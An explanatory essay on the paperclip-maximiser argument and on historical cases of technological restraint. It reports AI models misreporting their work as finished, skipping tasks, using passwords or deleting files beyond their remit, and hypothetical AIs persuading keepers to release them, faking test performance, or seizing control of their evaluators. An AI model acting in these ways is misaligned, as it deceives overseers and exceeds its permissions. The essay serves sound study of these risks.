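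Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, because of its superior planning and the technologies it could develop. He also thought the last step from human-level AI might take days rather than years. Even a machine on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might in his view persuade its keepers to release it. His evidence for this was a role-playing exercise in which Yudkowsky played the AI, which shows that people can be persuaded but gives little indication of how often. If AI improves more gradually and several developers remain at similar levels of capability, a system with a dangerous goal would have to defeat other capable AI systems as well as people.

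### Why asking for ten paperclips may not help

Bostrom argues in his 2014 book that limiting an AI's goal, for example to making exactly one million paperclips, might not make it stop. The reading-group guide uses ten paperclips instead, but the reasoning is the same.

Suppose the AI scores 1 if it has made ten paperclips and 0 if it hasn't, and always acts to make its expected score as high as possible. It makes ten and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It could have miscounted, or its camera could be faulty. If it stops now, its expected score is 0.999. Suppose that each further check finds and corrects nine tenths of whatever errors remain:

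| Further checks | Expected score | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

The gains from rechecking the count shrink quickly but never reach zero, and since nothing else affects the score, another check is always better than stopping. When ordinary recounts no longer help, the AI could build better cameras, then more computers to analyse the pictures, then defences around the paperclips. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

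A small penalty for effort makes the AI stop checking. If each check carries a penalty of 0.00001 on the same scale, the first two are worthwhile, but the third gains slightly less than the penalty, so the AI stops after two. Making the penalty ten thousand times smaller, at one billionth, adds only four checks, so the AI stops after six.

The same penalty does much less to limit an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Each new paperclip adds a full point, however many there are already. If the AI loses half a point for making each one, it carries on for as long as it can find metal at that penalty, and a very capable AI would keep finding ways to get metal at a lower penalty.

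Designers also have to penalise the right things. An AI penalised only for using its own electricity could run its checks on other people's computers. Designers could instead penalise every disturbance to the world, but they would then have to define a disturbance, which is about as hard as defining a safe goal in the first place. A deadline also helps. If the AI is scored on whether ten paperclips exist at noon, nothing it does after noon can raise its score, though it might still do something drastic just before noon.

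Another possibility is to have the AI accept any plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing and thought it was how people usually decide. An AI that needed to be only 99 per cent sure of success could stop straight away. But if the AI accepts every plan above 99 per cent, it has no reason to prefer a modest plan to a destructive one.

One reader of the guide suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". If the AI can't understand that part of the request, the reader argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a strong reply to stories in which the AI takes an order too literally, and today's models easily understand such a sentence. But the reply doesn't address an AI that understands the request and has a different goal. In one of Bostrom's examples,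 an AI with the goal of making people smile knows that its designers meant happiness, and paralyses people's faces into smiles anyway.

### Does today's training produce maximisers?

Developers train a leading AI model rather than writing a goal into it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human text, including novels, arguments, computer code and advice. People or other programs then score its answers, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When a computer can check the result of a task, such as whether a program runs, the score can come from that check.

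The main objection to the paperclip story is that training is unlikely to produce a machine with one fixed goal. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), criticises the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining, and later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

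Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals is irrelevant, and that he described a machine with one goal only because it is easier to explain. A simple example partly supports him. If an AI values a paperclip at two points and a staple at three, and each takes the same amount of wire, it will use all the wire for staples. If each extra staple is worth less than the last, the AI will make some of both, but it still won't leave any wire for people. A hundred goals would be no safer than one if the AI maximised their total and human welfare was not among them.

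This doesn't fully answer Amodei, because he also doubts that models pursue their goals by pure maximisation. People have many aims too, but habits, scruples and some concern for others stop most of them from taking everything they could use. A model that had learned these from human text would not behave much like a paperclip maximiser, though it could still have other faults.

Amodei thinks models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive, and that this combination could be catastrophic even without a drive to maximise. For example, a model might base its behaviour on the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. He also notes that models stay coherent for longer as they become more capable, because long tasks require it.

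*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) accepts that today's models are fairly mild but denies that this will last. It argues that the only practical ways for an AI to achieve something impressive are to imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless, or to search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. The essay attributes nearly all the abilities of today's language models to imitation, but argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to rely on search. Search tends to turn harmless aims into ruthless ones. For instance, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because not getting caught is all the search has to achieve.

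In the discussion below the essay, the author imagines millions of AI models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, as our ancestors did without an outside teacher. The author thinks that today's language models could not, and that an AI would need some way of selecting ideas by their results to do so. Over time, this selection would replace whatever the AI had learned from human text.

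A reader objected that human inventors also choose ideas by their results, yet their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. An AI that imitated people well enough might copy both the inventing and the restraint. The reader added that developers increasingly rely on training by results, so the division between imitation and search is less clear than the essay suggests. The essay is right about the commercial pressure, since companies want AI that can discover things nobody knows, and Amodei reported in January that models were already making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. But the essay doesn't show that training by results must remove everything a model learned from people.

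### The Hot Mess study

Researchers can measure whether AI models fail in consistent ways, which is one part of this dispute. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence, as they define it, is variance divided by error. Suppose three machines are each supposed to make ten paperclips:

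| Output over many attempts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The machine that always makes 13 and the one that makes 7 or 13 have equally large errors, but only the first behaves as if it had the wrong target. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probability the model assigns to each option.

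Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench) and safety questions, such as ones about the model being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

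The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, partly because harder questions take longer. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, whereas a system with a settled aim of staying switched on would answer more consistently.

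Larger models were not consistently more or less coherent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more coherent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions stayed about as coherent or became less so, though that trend was noisy. Among the small models that imitated an optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

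Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistics predicts. An AI can easily do this when answering a question, but averaging can't reverse an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. On this view, the paperclip maximiser is a misleading picture of how AI is likely to go wrong, though the accidents could still be very serious.

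### What the study's measure leaves out

Critics objected that this is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A machine that makes exactly ten paperclips 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise makes nine or eleven with equal probability, has an incoherence of 100 per cent, because its average is right and all of its tiny error is variance. A broken machine that never makes any paperclips has an incoherence of zero. The measure gives the share of a system's error that comes from variance. It doesn't measure how many errors the system makes or whether it can carry out a long plan. It would also count deliberate variety as incoherence in a game such as rock, paper, scissors, where a good player has to be unpredictable.

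The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They now use the narrower term "error incoherence" and have revised their summary to clarify that a model can become more reliable overall while its remaining errors become less consistent. They still think the measure is relevant to safety, because a wrong goal that changed between attempts would be less dangerous than one that every copy of the model shared.

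That is a reasonable defence, but the study can't detect the case that most worries Yudkowsky. A paperclip maximiser that understood it was being tested could give the right answers on a science exam until it was powerful enough to do something else. It would show little error of either kind.

The study also used tasks with clear right answers, such as choosing the correct option or writing a program that passes its tests. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of these tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improved, because other errors would shrink. Their experiments therefore give some evidence against goals arising by accident, but very little about goals that developers specify badly.

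### Models that pursue the appearance of success

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, offers recent evidence of badly specified goals. It describes one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and declared a job finished when it wasn't. On very hard tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear in their reports.

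In one project, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When the researcher asked such a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. So it could recognise that the work was incomplete, but it had still presented the work as finished.

A second copy of the AI, told to review the work critically, caught many of these faults but not all. Some reports were misleading enough to convince a reviewer that had been told to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. Redwood Research calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames training in which graders can't easily check whether work is good, so they reward work that looks good.

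These observations come from one person who used two models for unusually demanding work, and who acknowledges in the post that ordinary programming would reveal fewer problems. The writer gives about a 70 per cent chance that the faults will be much reduced within a year on tasks of similar difficulty, but expects them to persist where even experts struggle to judge the result. The post's interpretation is more tentative than its observations, because it is often hard to tell whether a model cut a corner or simply made a mistake.

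However, the models' errors generally made their work sound better than it was, whereas purely random errors would sometimes have made it sound worse. This is bias as the Hot Mess study defines it, and it appeared on tasks whose results are hard to check, which the study did not cover.

This resembles the paperclip story in one important way. Training rewarded a measure of success, and the models learned to satisfy it at the expense of what people wanted. This fits Bostrom's lesson about a badly designed goal better than Yudkowsky's lesson about an arbitrary one, because a desire to look successful is an unsurprising result of rewarding the appearance of success.

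In other respects these models behave almost like the opposite of a paperclip maximiser. Opus 4.5 stopped too soon and invented excuses, whereas the AI in the ten-paperclips example can't stop checking. Redwood Research attributes the models' behaviour to a jumble of habits that had earned high scores in training, and doesn't think they were pursuing a coherent goal or sabotaging the work on purpose.

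Some models go too far in pursuit of a task. According to the post, they sometimes use passwords they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed, which Anthropic calls "overeagerness". The Claude models that broke into real organisations during hacking exercises in 2026 are a more serious example, and closer to the thought experiment, because they kept pursuing an assigned goal after doing so had begun to harm outsiders. But each had a limited task to finish, and none tried to gather resources for some larger purpose of its own.

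The post describes how apparent-success-seeking could still lead to disaster. If developers judge an AI's work over increasingly long periods, the AI might learn to interfere with later judgements as well as the first one. Eventually, the most reliable way to get a good verdict would be to control the people and machines that give it. Such an AI would maximise approval instead of paperclips, but it would have the same reason to take power. Attempts to correct the fault could also hide it, because companies prefer models that behave well in use, and a model that had learned to cheat only where nobody would notice would seem to behave well.

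### How well the premises hold up

The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently has good support. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant machine with a worthless aim, and the models that Redwood Research describes combine great ability with behaviour that would seem dishonest in a colleague. But some combinations of ability and goal are much more likely than others, because a model gets its abilities and tendencies from the same human text and feedback.

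The claim that most goals would lead an AI to acquire resources and resist shutdown is convincing for open-ended goals, but weaker for goals that are brief or need few resources. The word "most" adds little, because there is no agreed way to count goals and developers don't choose them at random. An AI company that is told to increase its profits, and gives its own AI the same instruction, has chosen an open-ended goal. Correcting a spreadsheet by Friday is a limited one.

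Present systems give the least support to the idea that an AI would maximise a single goal. The models in these studies behave differently from one attempt to the next, give up early and follow habits that serve no single goal. This may change, because customers will pay more for an AI that keeps working towards a result for weeks, and developers train for that persistence. But an AI can be persistent without being a maximiser, just as a good employee can work on a project for months and then stop.

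No existing AI has the power that the story requires. Models have become capable enough to do real damage to computer systems, but that is far from defeating everyone who would try to stop them. An AI could gain that power without any warning that the story's other premises were also true, because a rise in ability reveals little about an AI's goals.

The thought experiment can show only that catastrophe is possible. That is enough to refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that turning people into paperclips was wrong. But it can't show how often training produces a maximiser, how often a maximiser's goals leave out human welfare, or how often people would fail to notice in time. The studies of real models provide some evidence, but only about systems that people can still correct.

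A low probability of a paperclip maximiser would not mean a low probability of disaster. An AI could also be dangerous if it had an unstable persona, as Amodei describes, sought approval, as Redwood Research describes, or got distracted while running a nuclear plant. Evidence against one of these possibilities may be evidence for another.

When Bostrom used the example in 2003, he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected superintelligence to arrive sooner or later if it was feasible, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, especially the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If the nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its risks as well as those of superintelligence.

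## What past warnings and past restraint show

People who want AI to advance quickly cite predicted disasters that never came, while people who want restraint cite technologies that societies held back. The same questions apply to every case: did the feared harm appear, what did people hold back and for how long, and what did they give up by doing so?

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University combined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined DNA into the bacterium. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, thought this was dangerous, and Berg decided not to continue. New methods soon made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to suspend three kinds of experiment,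 and they all did, including those who disagreed with the request.

The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Participants recommended that the research continue, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a ban on a few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept limits on their own work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, made safety guidelines a condition of its grants and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

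Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, studied the episode as a possible precedent for AI and concluded that the feared dangers were close to non-existent. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments in 33 years "without reported incident" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better in 1975. Many of those scientists already thought a disaster unlikely, so their caution may have been reasonable even though the danger turned out to be almost non-existent.

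The pause delayed some promising research and hurt the scientists politically. They had hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government out, but Congress took up the subject anyway. By 1977, according to the magazine Distillations, Berg was complaining to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". But the conference also made laboratories safer in general, because it forced safety training on biologists who had moved into the field without knowing how to handle microbes.

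It is less clear that the precautions would have stopped a real danger. One was a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was not supposed to survive outside the laboratory, but Grace reports that it was hardier than its makers believed.

### Biological weapons

The case for banning biological weapons rested on evidence rather than conjecture, since Japan had spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but has no inspection system.

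The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicion, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

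Most states seem to have obeyed the ban, and no government is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945. They gave up little by obeying, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. That may be true of civilian biotechnology, which flourished in America under the NIH guidelines. The claim fits the biological weapons ban poorly, because the country that cheated had a large arsenal that the others lacked, and they were lucky that it never used it.

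### Nuclear power and golden rice

Civil nuclear power did cause the harm people feared. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 30 people within months and may eventually kill several thousand through cancer. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

The response was much larger than these figures would suggest. Italy closed all its nuclear plants by 1990, after a referendum, and 94 per cent of voters in 2011 rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power but made it very expensive. Reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for precedents for AI. Only two US reactors begun since 1978 have entered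 service.

AI Impacts estimates the deaths caused by restraint on nuclear power by supposing that nuclear plants replaced other sources for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if it replaced coal, or 2,400 if it replaced gas. The higher figure is now hard to reach, since by 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity and nuclear plants would have to replace all of it. In Germany, closing half the nuclear plants caused an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. Restraint has therefore probably caused more deaths than the accidents that prompted it, though looser rules might also have led to more accidents.

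Genetically modified (GM) crops met similar resistance with less cause. The European Union approved no new ones between about 1998 and 2004. Farmers elsewhere planted them on a vast scale, and a 2016 review by the American National Academies found no evidence that they were riskier to eat than ordinary crops. Some weeds became resistant to the herbicides that farmers used with GM crops, a real but familiar problem.

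Critics of caution most often cite golden rice. In 2000, scientists announced that they had modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds several hundred thousand children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had already lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay. They assumed that the rice was ready early in the century, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders later had trouble with yields. Campaigners and regulators therefore caused only part of the delay.

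### The nanotechnology scare

Michael Crichton's fiction contributed to two of these alarms. The 1971 film of his novel *The Andromeda Strain* is often said to have increased fears of recombinant DNA. His novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that kills people, appeared in 2002. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. That spring newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later denied using the phrase.

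The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future. The academies were more concerned about ordinary manufactured nanoparticles, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. They recommended that regulators treat these particles as new chemicals, and that companies avoid releasing free nanoparticles into the environment until researchers knew more. They did not recommend a general moratorium. Four years later, experiments on mice supported the concern about nanoparticles by showing that long carbon nanotubes could cause inflammation like that from asbestos.

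Hardly anyone gave up research because of grey goo, but the scare still did damage. In 2004, just after he and Phoenix had published their safer design, Drexler complained that scientists in unrelated fields had tried to distance themselves from grey goo by denying that molecular manufacturing was possible. He had described the danger in 1986 because he feared that the public would see only the benefits. Drexler had a stake in the dispute, since the scientists were dismissing his own proposals, and some chemists had technical reasons for their doubts.

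### Two recent restrictions in biology

In October 2014, after several accidents in American government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Two teams had earlier altered bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Virologists objected that the pause also covered animal research needed for testing treatments, and the NIH soon exempted several projects. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the research covered by the pause, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so it is not yet clear whether the warnings were a false alarm.

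The warning about mirror life is newer. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life uses only one. Its proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and predators that keep other bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. They thought it would be at least ten years before anyone could make one, and asked researchers not to try. Some of them had been working towards making one. So far, researchers give up little by holding back, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without a mirror organism.

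| Case | Did the feared harm appear? | What people held back, and for how long | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Three kinds of experiment, for about seven months; looser limits afterwards | Some delayed research and years of political conflict |
| Biological weapons | Yes, in wartime before the ban; a fatal leak in 1979 | State programmes, since 1975, though the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 | Little for the states that complied |
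| Civil nuclear power | Yes, on a smaller scale than many feared | Most new American reactors since the late 1970s; all nuclear power in Italy since 1990 | Billions of dollars and probably thousands of deaths a year |
| GM crops and golden rice | No known harm to people who ate them | New European approvals for about six years; golden rice for over 20 | Blindness and deaths, in disputed numbers |
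| Nanotechnology | No grey goo; some nanotubes harmed mice | Almost nothing | A distorted debate |
| Research on more dangerous viruses | Not that anyone has established | New American funding, for about three years | Some delayed studies |
| Mirror life | Nobody has made it | Attempts to make mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Little so far |

### The argument from false alarms

Critics of the warnings about AI mostly cite a different set of past warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) mentions nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, each of which was supposed to destroy civilisation. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. In *AI and Rumors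 of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

The list is good evidence that eminent experts can raise false alarms. Morgenthau was as eminent in his field as Hinton is in AI, and he was still wrong. This weakens the case for fearing AI mainly because its inventors do. The list is much weaker evidence about AI itself, because the reasons farmers managed to feed eight billion people have nothing to do with whether developers can control a superintelligence.

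The arithmetic is also less comforting than it looks. Suppose that each of 20 independent warnings had a 10 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that all of them would pass harmlessly is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

A run of 20 false alarms would be a little surprising if each such warning had a 10 per cent chance of being right, but it would not rule out a chance that high.

Some of the supposedly false alarms were also partly right. Lewis cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure counts only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, so the pundit foresaw a pandemic and was not far off about the death toll. Mueller recalls predictions after the First World War that another war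 would wipe out European civilisation with gas. Armies hardly used gas in the next war, but it killed more than 60 million people.

Sceptics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, thinks that frightening stories help AI companies attract investment, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of its own genius. A company may profit from making its product sound powerful. But the scientists of the 1970s tended to underestimate the risks of their own work. Berg and others noticed that their colleagues thought everyone's experiments risky except their own, and Pollack admitted that he might have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work. If AI researchers share this bias, they could be underestimating the risks of AI.

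### Three replies, and what is wrong with them

One reply is that some disasters did not happen because people prevented them, which is what Brown and Duguid meant by a self-unfulfilling prophecy. Pitcher's own example of a false alarm, the Y2K bug, illustrates this. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and The Critic's *AI* (2023) describes predictions that power stations, banks and planes would fail when 1999 became 2000. Pitcher worked on the problem in the British Cabinet Office, and says that nothing happened "because we were on top of it". The Social Science Research Council likewise describes the bug as a challenge successfully met. But it is hard to know how much damage the repairs prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

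The ozone layer is a better example. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase the gases out. Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer and have since measured the gases declining in the atmosphere and the ozone starting to recover, so there is direct evidence that the danger was real.

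A second reply is that nobody could be around to record a true alarm about extinction. Similarly, a survey of surviving Russian roulette players would find no deaths, however dangerous the game. This is correct, but it only removes a reason for confidence without giving a reason for fear. It also doesn't apply to near misses or to smaller disasters, which leave plenty of survivors. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. Incidents like this suggest that fear of nuclear war was more reasonable than the absence of such a war makes it seem.

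The result also depends on which cases one counts. Lewis regards nuclear war as the one real threat to human existence, whereas Palladium and Mueller count the fear of it as a mistake. All three leave out cases in which people ignored a warning and great harm followed. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and found only four in which governments had clearly regulated something harmless. Many of the others concerned real risks or risks that scientists had not settled. Their count of false alarms is slanted towards a low number because it excludes the unsettled cases.

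Together, these replies can protect any warning from refutation. If the disaster comes, the warning was right, and if it doesn't, people either prevented it or were lucky. Mueller makes the same complaint about forecasts, noting that someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can boast afterwards of having been "90 percent right".

He has a point, though a forecast of this kind does lose some credibility each time nothing happens. Suppose you are evenly divided between a forecaster who puts the risk at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent. If the decade passes safely, the probability that the first forecaster was right falls from 50 per cent to

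0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47 per cent.

That penalty is very small, and it would take many decades of survival to discredit the first forecaster. People who give such warnings should therefore also make predictions that others can check sooner. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents, which came with a date, is an example.

A fair way to test the claim that people averted a disaster is to see what happens when they relax their precautions. Biologists loosened the rules on recombinant DNA year after year and no epidemic followed, so that alarm was mistaken, though it may have been sensible at the time. Restraint on nuclear weapons has not yet been tested this way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, so such a test may now be starting.

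### When restraint has held

Restraint has tended to last when few parties were involved, they did not much want what they gave up, they had an alternative to it, and others could check that they complied. No case had all of these advantages. The biological weapons ban, for example, had no inspections, which allowed the Soviet Union to run a weapons programme in violation of it.

A very valuable technology may go undeveloped if nobody in particular can profit from it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research on it. But the benefits would be spread over the whole world, and no company could charge for them. AI Impacts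 calls uncertainty about who stands to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. There is less uncertainty about who gains from AI, because companies already sell it.

AI's military value makes restraint harder still. Nixon could give up germ weapons without giving up medicine. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a state could not restrict military AI without also restricting the AI that makes its economy productive, and that this is the most important barrier to an agreement. In the paper's rough assessment, AI compares badly with past cases of arms control on most of eight criteria. A narrow rule, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, would be easier because it would not harm the civilian economy.

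The evidence on the number of actors is mixed. The field of recombinant DNA was small in 1974, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, partly because of commercial pressure. But companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and more strictly than most universities did. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and Dobie (2026) notes in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have asked the American government for limits. He thinks people who pose a threat rarely ask others to stop them. The biologists of 1974 and 2024 did something similar, but they stopped their own work without waiting for a law. Apart from short delays like Anthropic's, the AI companies want limits that bind everyone before they hold back themselves.

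Grace found in 2015 that Asilomar had more support from leading scientists than worries about AI did. That difference has mostly disappeared, now that two pioneers of AI and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have called for caution. Another difference has grown, because AI already employs many people who would have to change what they do, whereas a moratorium on mirror life would require a few laboratories not to create something new. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading, which favours limits on the next generation of models.

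Inspectors can see a large datacentre, but they can't easily see what it is doing. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear plant is recognisable before it is finished, while a datacentre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) nevertheless takes the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons as models for a pause on large training runs. Arms inspectors once had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe this case, say that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI that could reveal a harmful system in advance. Inspectors could still count chips and measure electricity, which would be enough to enforce a limit on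 the size of training runs but not a rule that models must be safe.

The availability of substitutes explains much of the history of nuclear power. France had little oil when prices soared in 1973, so it built reactors, which now supply about 70 per cent of its electricity, while Germany could fall back on coal. Some users of AI also have a substitute, such as a hospital that can keep using this year's model if it can't have next year's. A company or an army that fears a rival's better model has no such alternative, and these buyers most want the models that a pause would stop.

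Timing may also make AI harder to restrain. Large-scale gas attacks began in 1915, but states did not ban chemical weapons completely until 1993. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945, and the treaty against their spread followed in 1968. *The Tragedy of Productivity* conjectures that governments will have less time with AI and must act before anyone has used the dangerous version. The response to mirror life shows that people can act that early, at least when hardly anyone stands to lose by it.

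Those who want a pause that ends when AI is safe have few treaties to copy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys agreements on weapons and the environment, and finds that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover early withdrawal by a single state. The recombinant DNA guidelines are a better model, since their drafters expected to relax them and did. Nuclear power is a warning, because the American rules became stricter for years. AI Impacts points out that regulators get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit for what goes right. By keeping plants from being built, the rules also kept engineers from learning to build them cheaply and safely.

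Past restraint was also incomplete, but the world could mostly tolerate the lapses. The Soviet Union ignored the biological weapons ban for two decades without causing a pandemic. If some countries build reactors while others refuse, the risk grows roughly with the number of reactors. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case controls as good as those on nuclear power would be inadequate. Grace illustrates the problem with a microbe that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Precautions that halve the rate of escape also halve the harm if the microbe causes only a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they delay that by only about a month.
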